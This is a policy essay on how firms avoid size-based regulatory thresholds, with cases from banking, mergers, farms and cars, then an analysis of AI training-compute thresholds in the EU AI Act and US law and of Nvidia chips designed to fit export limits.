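In *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024) studied how hog farm rules affected Iowa's rivers. The rules reduced ammonia levels downstream of large farms, which they covered, by 6 to 9 percentage points, but didn't reduce phosphorus levels. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules made little difference to water quality overall, because the number of mid-sized farms was growing relative to large ones.

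This fits the idea that avoidance cancelled much of the benefit, but the number of mid-sized farms could have grown for other reasons. The study doesn't establish how many of them would have been large without the rule.

### Banks that lend less where the law wants more

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages US banks to lend in the poorer parts of the communities they serve. A 1995 reform set a threshold of $250 million in assets. Examiners assessed banks above it every two years on their lending, investments and branches, and those below it every five years, mainly on lending.

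*Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks bunched below $250 million between 1996 and 2004, but not before the reform, and not at $150 million or $350 million. The paper estimates that there were 598 extra year-end reports below $250 million over those nine years when compared with bank sizes before the reform, or 410 when compared with a fitted curve. That is an average of 46 to 66 banks a year.

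A bank counted as small if its assets were under $250 million at the end of either of the two previous years, so it could have kept that status by dipping below the limit briefly every second December. Yet the banks seem to have actually slowed their growth. After the reform, those that had previously held between $200 million and $250 million in assets grew by 4.4 percentage points a year less than other small banks, mostly because they lent less.

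These banks also rejected more applications for the loans the Act is meant to encourage. The rejection rate for those loans rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points relative to the banks' other loans, which is a noticeable increase given that banks across the whole sample rejected about 13% of mortgage applications. Other banks in the same neighbourhoods didn't lend more to make up for it.

Avoiding the threshold defeats the purpose of the Act. The threshold only identifies banks that can afford a more demanding test, and a bank with $260 million in assets isn't dangerous. When a bank stays at $249 million, nobody is safer, and some people don't get a mortgage they would otherwise have gotten.

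Cespedes and colleagues also report fewer small businesses and 4.1% to 4.4% fewer patents by individual inventors in counties with more of these banks. The evidence on rejected loans is more convincing, because the patent result seems large for so few banks to have caused and counties can differ in many other ways. The threshold reduced the Act's benefit, but most of the research that Cespedes and colleagues review finds that the Act as a whole still increased lending in poor areas.

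The bunching at $250 million disappeared in 2005, when regulators lightened the tests for banks with up to $1 billion in assets. None appeared at the new $1 billion threshold. This may be because banks near $1 billion had already paid for the staff and systems that the full test required, so they had less to gain by staying below it.

### Mergers too small to report

US merger notification rules exempt small deals on the assumption that they rarely harm competition, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains. An exempt merger can still be illegal, but the authorities have to find out about it some other way.

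In 2000 Congress raised the main threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million, starting in 2001. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still had to be reported. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between direct competitors rose sharply. Most of these firms didn't have to shrink or disguise their deals, because the threshold had risen above them.

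Other firms do adjust their deals to stay below the notification threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports an unusual number of deals valued just below the threshold between 2001 and 2019. The cluster moved each year when the threshold did, and it didn't appear in hotel and property deals, which never need notification. Buyers paid less up front and made up for it with other terms, such as later payments that depended on results or a job for the target's chief executive.

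Some firms also kept the price secret. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that after 2001 the number of deals with undisclosed values rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with published values. Firms have little reason to hide the terms of a merger that the authorities already know about, but announcing the terms of an exempt one might attract the authorities' attention.

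Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that an increase in mergers between competitors doesn't prove that customers were harmed. This was a fair criticism of the 2019 paper, but Kepler and his co-authors have since found that retail prices rose after such deals, and Wollmann has studied how patients fared at American kidney dialysis centres.

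Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use centres nearby. A local market may consist of two centres worth $3 million to $5 million each. If one buys the other, local competition ends, but the deal is far too small to report. *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's summary of his results in Microeconomic Insights, reports that about 4,000 centres changed hands between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals exempt from reporting. The authorities forced the buyer to sell centres in up to 90% of reported deals that would have left very little local competition, but almost never in comparable exempt deals. After exempt deals that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%.

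Wollmann estimates that requiring notification for every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. These figures leave out the firms' spending on paperwork, but even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt centres, that would be about $200 million, less than a tenth of the benefit. How far the result applies to other industries is less clear, because few have markets this small or customers this ill.

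The price of a merger is a poor measure of the harm it does. A firm that cuts the price from $55 million to $49 million avoids review without making the merger less harmful.

### Cars made heavier to meet an easier target

Japan sets fuel economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. This makes some sense, since a large car would have to improve far more than a small one to meet a single target. But it also gives carmakers a reason to add weight. For example, adding 10 kg might lower a car's fuel economy by 0.1 km per litre but move it into a class where the target is 2 km per litre lower.

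Ito and Sallee (2014, *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*) studied every car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They found more than twice as many models at the weights where the fuel-economy target dropped as at nearby weights. When the government changed those weights, the clusters moved to the new ones. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made 10% of models heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg. The 10% is a share of models, so the share of cars sold could be higher or lower.

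Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the rule was meant to reduce, and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee put the loss at around $1 billion a year, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Carmakers did harm by adding weight to qualify for the easier target, whereas a bank does little damage by shrinking for a day.

A single target for all cars would remove the incentive to add weight, but makers of heavy cars would find it expensive to meet. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that Ito and Sallee found the weight-based rule cheaper than a single target without trading, but twice as expensive as a single target that let carmakers trade credits. With trading, the maker of a heavy car can buy credits from the maker of an efficient one, and nobody gains by adding weight.

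### How the cases compare

The table runs roughly from the cases where avoidance probably lowers the risk to those where it does harm:

| What firms did | Does the measured quantity cause the harm? | Does the change last? | Where does the activity go? | What is lost? | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites switched to safer substances | Yes | Usually | It ends | Site security, now less necessary | Lower, but evidence is thin |
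| Chemical sites kept smaller stocks | Yes | Perhaps only while the rule applies | Partly to trucks and suppliers | Site security | Probably lower, but evidence is thin |
| Plants accepted emission limits | Yes | Yes, if someone enforces the limit | Mostly ends; little evidence on moves | Stricter controls and monitoring | Probably lower; thin evidence on actual emissions |
| GE Capital cut its short-term funding | Largely | Yes | Other firms bought many of the loans | Federal Reserve supervision | Lower, though designation was only one cause |
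| US banks stayed below $10 billion | Only loosely | Usually a few years | Unclear | Some lending, and the stricter rules | Little change; mixed evidence |
| Hog farms opened just below 2,500 animals | Yes | Yes | Probably to other exempt farms | Manure controls | Little change; thin evidence on how much avoidance contributed |
| Foreign banks moved assets to US branches | Partly | Yes | To a less regulated part of the same bank | Capital held in the US | Mostly moved |
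| Large banks cut derivatives at year-end | Hardly, for offsetting contracts | No | It returns in January | Extra capital | Hidden |
| French firms declared 49 employees | No | Nothing really shrank | It stays where it was | Works councils and profit-sharing | Hidden |
| Banks stayed below $250 million | No | Until the 2005 reform | Other banks didn't replace the loans | Loans in poorer areas | Aim defeated; thinner evidence on local businesses |
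| Firms priced mergers below the notification line | Only loosely | The merger is permanent | It goes ahead unseen | Antitrust review | Higher in dialysis; thin evidence elsewhere |
| Carmakers added weight | Yes, and it rose | For as long as the car is in use | It stays on the road | Fuel economy | Higher |

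## What do AI compute thresholds count, and where do they leave room for avoidance?

AI compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. They leave the most room for avoidance where a model becomes more capable without much counted training, for example by learning from a stronger model's answers. The European Union partly addresses this. Its threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter tier, and the European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that tier.

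### Counting to 10^25

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. This gives a simple formula:

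training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer that trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The developer could also calculate this from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 26.3 days at 40% of their top speed again gives about 9 × 10^24. At 45%, the total is just over 10^25.

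The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method and accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.17 × 10^25.

It also matters what the developer includes. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or solve harder problems. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, this fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers may also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. Suppose one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens came from a model of the same size, and the developer generated ten trillion to get them and threw the rest away:

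| What the developer counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning at 1% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning at 14% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training and generating the synthetic text it kept | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training and generating all the synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The same model is above the threshold by two of these counts and below it by three. The Commission wants developers to include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating all synthetic text, even text they discarded, except text that is publicly accessible.

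Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method isn't critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error changes the date on which a developer crosses a threshold by a little over two months. This reasoning works for a company that means to build the largest model it can, but not for one whose model will stay near the threshold, which is the kind of company with a reason to dispute the count.

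### A presumption that works in both directions

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must document the model and publish a summary of the training data.

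Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classes the model as having systemic risk. This requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computers long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they have to keep monitoring the total throughout development. The count is cumulative, so a developer can't lower it for a reporting date, as a bank can by reducing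 its derivatives.

A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. This resembles the defence Microsoft used for Bing under the Digital Markets Act, but here the provider has to comply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, but it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. This gets easier for a model near 10^25 as the frontier advances, because the comparison is with the best models of the day. A developer slightly above the threshold may therefore do better by contesting its model's status than by training a weaker one.

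The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
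- the number of registered end users

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the top tier even without a designation, because the legal test is capability and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. But a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the tier. For any other model, somebody at the Commission or on the panel has to notice how capable it is.

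EU officials and their scientific advisers have only recently begun to scrutinize AI model providers. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The AI Act's scientific panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

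The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law that mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute threshold.

### The laws that start at 10^26

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.) California also counts integer operations, while the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones.

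SB 53 adds a second test based on revenue. Every developer above the threshold of 10^26 operations must publish some information about its models and report serious safety incidents. Only "large" developers, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. A company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by putting its research laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its passage, closely follows California's approach.

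A revenue test may miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. If no investor controls the start-up, it may have no affiliate whose revenue would bring it above $500 million. California still requires such a company to report incidents, but exempts it from the duty to plan.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce safety risks. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government about models above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

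### What the count leaves out

A model can become more capable in several ways that add little or nothing to its counted training. The Commission's guidelines deal with some of them:

| How the model becomes more capable | Does it count in the EU? | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the same provider | Yes | None needed, though Heim and Koessler would exclude it |
| Further training by an unrelated company | Usually only if it exceeds a third of the original compute | The Commission may revise the fraction |
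| Reuse or merging of earlier models | Yes, including the compute that trained them | None needed |
| More computation or better tools when people use it | No | Tests of capability |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Generating private data counts, but training the other model doesn't | A separate rule for such models |
| Better methods learned from experiments | No | A lower threshold over time, or tests of capability |

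Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, and developers would have to measure again every time somebody adjusted a model. The second reason is weaker now because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took half as much compute as pre-training, the invented model would total 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. Leaving later training out of the count would also give developers a reason to move work there from pre-training. The Commission avoids this problem by treating everything a provider does to a model, from the start of pre-training onward, as part of the same model.

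Dividing the work among several companies doesn't by itself reduce the compute that counts toward the threshold. A developer that starts from existing parameters has to add the compute that produced them to its own total. Work a contractor does on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and if a consortium has a model developed, the Commission usually regards the consortium's coordinator as the provider. These rules work better than many common-control tests in other fields because they apply to the model rather than its owners.

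They are weaker when an unrelated company modifies a finished model. The European Commission normally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A company could therefore use almost 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a whole model, to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a new provider. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a bigger model, so a fixed number would have treated the same change differently in large and small models.

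But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, often at little cost. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the threshold "primarily forward-looking". The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if a smaller modification clearly changed what a model could do.

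The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one (the parent). The student can acquire some of the parent's abilities with far less compute. The Commission tells providers they need not count the compute used to train the parent, even if the parent is their own model.

There are sensible reasons to leave out the parent model's compute. If the parent took 10^26 FLOP, counting it in full would put even a tiny student in the top tier. A company that imitates a competitor's model also usually can't know how much compute the competitor used. But if the parent is left out entirely, a student may be nearly as capable as a top-tier model with a total well below 10^25 FLOP.

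New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. This would have exempted small distilled models, but it would presumably have missed more of the larger ones as computing became cheaper. In the EU, the Commission would have to designate a distilled model based on its test results.

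Computation at the time of use leaves a gap that no method of counting training compute can close. A model may solve harder problems, with no change to its parameters, if it reasons for longer before answering or if another company connects it to a web browser and other programs. The European Commission asks providers who contest their status to describe the tools they expect a model to use, and models already in the top tier need risk assessments throughout their lifecycle. A model below the threshold gets no such assessment unless the Commission designates it for the top tier.

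Keeping a model inside the company doesn't reliably avoid the EU's duties either. They begin when a provider places a model on the market, but the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if it is used internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt.

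### A first filter or a poor proxy?

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. A developer that used a large amount would have to notify the government and test its model, and the tests would help determine which safeguards it needs. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training, and a company that rents out computers can check the figure without learning how the model works. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers.

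Heim and Koessler also think the threshold is fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a less capable, and usually less dangerous, model. By this reasoning, a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below 10^25 is more like a chemical plant that reduces its stock than a bank that shrinks for a day. Heim and Koessler don't count gradual efficiency improvements as circumvention, since developers would make them anyway.

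Cohere, which develops language models, takes the opposite view in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of an essay by Sara Hooker, who led its research lab. It argues that better data, new designs and improvements after pre-training can all make a model more capable with little extra compute, and that a model's risks also depend on how people use it. Cohere warns that developers might "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks".

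One of Cohere's examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Falcon is about 22 times as large, but by the formula it took roughly five times as much compute, because its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion. The Llama model came out about seven months later, so the example mainly shows that compute is a poor way to compare models from different times.

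Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the current thresholds. This was already doubtful for the EU's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra, its largest model for 2023, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. As a developer, Cohere has an interest in where the threshold lies. But its main point is right, and Heim and Koessler accept much of it. They call compute an imperfect proxy, expect it to miss some risky models and recommend adding other measures. They object that Hooker describes existing laws inaccurately and overlooks that compute thresholds are meant only as a first filter.

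The two sides mostly disagree about how much harm a crude filter does. Under the EU Act, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify regulators, manage risks and secure the model. A needless notification is a small burden, but the other duties are larger, so a badly placed threshold does more harm than the word "filter" suggests. Providers can contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk, which reduces this harm. If officials use their power to designate models below the threshold, they can also catch risky models that it misses.

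### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much of it developers would spend on training models for release, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They compared this with an April 2025 count based on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models:

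| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Range with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The central forecasts imply that the number of models above 10^25 will grow by about 60% a year from April 2025, and that the number above 10^26 will almost triple each year. California's 10^26 threshold would then cover more models at the end of 2028 than the EU's 10^25 threshold did in 2025.

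The forecast depends heavily on guesses about how much compute developers will buy and how they will divide it. Epoch's data also include only notable models, which probably makes the counts too low. But some of these models will never reach the European market, and some may not be general-purpose. The forecast therefore shows how quickly a fixed threshold can come to cover more models, but not how many models officials will have to supervise.

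France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the EU threshold, partly to help their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support revising it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the number through a delegated act. It listed a review among its 2026 priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it still hadn't committed to a new number, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the existing one within months.

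Whether the threshold should rise depends on what the regulator wants to catch. If efficiency doubles every year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 can do what would have taken 8 × 10^25 in 2025. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, would then have to lower the threshold to keep catching models that have it, while one who wants to watch only the most advanced models would have to raise it. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the second aim, but a dangerous model is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

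Cohere suggests replacing fixed thresholds with ones that change over time. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their central forecast, 14 to 16 new models would meet this test each year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. Developers would also have no permanent number to stay below. But they would find it harder to predict whether their models would be covered, because a rival's larger run could raise the threshold. Banks already have a similar problem with their G-SIB scores. A regulator would also need reliable figures for runs that companies prefer to keep secret.

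### Regulating the developer instead

Another option is to attach the duties to the developer. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, together with its affiliates, and apply to everything it builds. The company could not then escape the law by distilling a model, moving work to a later stage of training or keeping a model for internal use. This approach suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its computers from theft or letting employees report dangers. California's revenue test already does this in part.

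A spending threshold would bring back the problems of common control, because a large company could fund a separate laboratory and buy most of its output without formally controlling it. The rule would also need a definition of AI research, which companies could dispute as they dispute user counts. A small company that modified a powerful open model might spend too little to be covered, so regulators would still need a way to cover individual models, whether by compute, tests or designation.

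## Has anyone yet designed a chip or a model to stay below a limit?

Nvidia has designed several chips to stay below US export limits. There is no well-known case of a developer designing a model to stay below a legal compute threshold, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

### Same arithmetic, slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, required a licence for any chip that met two conditions at once, and would normally refuse it:

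- The chip scored 4,800 or more for processing performance, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips.

Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by designing a chip that failed one. Nvidia sold versions of its A100 and H100 chips in China with the same processing performance but slower links. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach the higher speed, but Nvidia said in November 2022 that buyers couldn't reprogram the first of the slower versions, the A800, to exceed the limit.

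These figures come from Nvidia's specifications:

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Covered by the 2022 limits? | Covered by the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

### The H20 fits under the next limit

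About a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of link speed. The Bureau explained that some chips outside the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The new limits covered any data centre chip that scored at least 4,800, and any that scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

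The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. Three chips that each score 1,700 can together do slightly more arithmetic than an A100. If each chip has an area of 280 square millimetres, its density is 6.1, so the rule covers it.

The Bureau also created a lower tier, in which an exporter could sell to China after notifying the Bureau and waiting up to 25 days for a review. It covered chips scoring from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, below 3.2, so it avoided the lower tier too. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the US limits.

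Nvidia did something similar with a graphics card for gamers. The 2023 rule exempted chips that weren't designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia released a version for China that scored about 4,700.

Nvidia cut much more from the H20 than it had from the H800. The new rule measured arithmetic, and the H20 can do only about a seventh as much of it as an H100, which makes it a poor chip for training. But the rule didn't measure memory speed or link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's and kept the full link speed. How fast a model answers questions often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was still good at running models.

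### Licences instead of redesigns

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials used their discretion to restrict a chip that was below the published limits, much as the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. But Becher reports that they reversed course three months later.

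In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

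This policy makes it hard to export another chip like the H20. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the US when the Bureau published the rule. Exporters can send China at most half as many units as they ship to US customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. They must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory has to test samples.

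AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit, but this isn't avoidance. AMD was already selling the chip, and the Bureau names it as an example of what the policy covers. Products can therefore also cluster below a threshold because officials set it just above existing ones.

US officials approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. In July 2026, a senior US official told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" of them (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping these chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia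 hasn't explained why, and that China has restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that limits this. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a combined score of more than 12 million, or about 750 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several buildings.

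### DeepSeek trains V3 on H800s

The H800 shows that a chip designed to meet a limit may still pose much of the risk the limit was meant to address. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported training it on 2,048 H800s. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

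6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures are consistent with this. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which implies the chips ran at about a third of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

V3's training compute was therefore about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This doesn't suggest that DeepSeek was avoiding the threshold, since it could have used almost three times as much compute and stayed below it. The EU's duties for models above the threshold also didn't begin until August 2025. With the same chips, DeepSeek would have needed nearly six months to reach 10^25 FLOP, instead of about two.

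DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow links by limiting how many machines each token's data could travel to and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. This took skill and some computing power, but they still trained a strong model.

One reading is that the 2022 limits failed. Nvidia legally sold chips that matched the H100's processing performance, and a Chinese company used them to build a model close to the best in the world. The Bureau's reasons for changing the rule support this view.

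The other reading is that the controls worked with a delay. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the Bureau restricted the H800, so it probably used chips that Nvidia had sold before the restriction. The 2023 limits would mainly affect later models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Kumar and Manning list GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times V3's total, so with more chips DeepSeek might have trained a larger model.

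The first reading seems right about the 2022 limits, because slower links did little to reduce what the chips could do. But V3 isn't evidence of whether the 2023 limits failed, since DeepSeek trained it on chips that predate them. Having to use the H20 probably slowed training in China, though it did much less to limit how many people could use a finished model.

The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million allows about 750 chips like DeepSeek's, which could repeat V3's training run in five months, so the limit would slow such a project but not prevent it. However, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for using remote access to train models for Chinese companies, which might cover the same project.

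### Looking for bunching among models

Nvidia had more reason to stay below a limit than most model developers do. It would have lost most of its Chinese sales if its chips had exceeded the export limits, whereas a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can still sell it in the EU if it meets extra obligations. So it is plausible that no developer has trained a smaller model to avoid regulation. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence of this, because a developer that had done so would have little reason to announce it.

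The statistical test that revealed bunching among banks wouldn't help much yet, because too few models are close to the limit. Kumar and Manning's April 2025 count found only about 28 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models were equally common just below 10^25, we would expect only one or two between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25.

Most compute figures are also estimates, since many developers don't publish theirs. Anthropic, for example, told the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model, but didn't give him the actual figure. Suppose four developers each stopped at 9.5 × 10^24:

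| Accuracy of the estimates | Where the four models might appear | Other models expected in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 5% | 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 |
| Within 30% | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 7 or 8 |
| Within a factor of two | 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 17 |

Four extra models would stand out if the figures were accurate, but the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so the extra models could easily be due to chance.

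Developers also pass thresholds quickly. At 7.7% growth a year, a bank takes about 15 months to go from $10 billion to $11 billion in assets. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At that rate, a developer would go from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 in about three weeks. In practice, its next model would probably use several times as much compute as the last and skip the range near the threshold.

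Kumar and Manning found no standard statistical curve that clearly fitted the training compute of past models, so the number of models that would fall near the threshold without a rule is also uncertain.

### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

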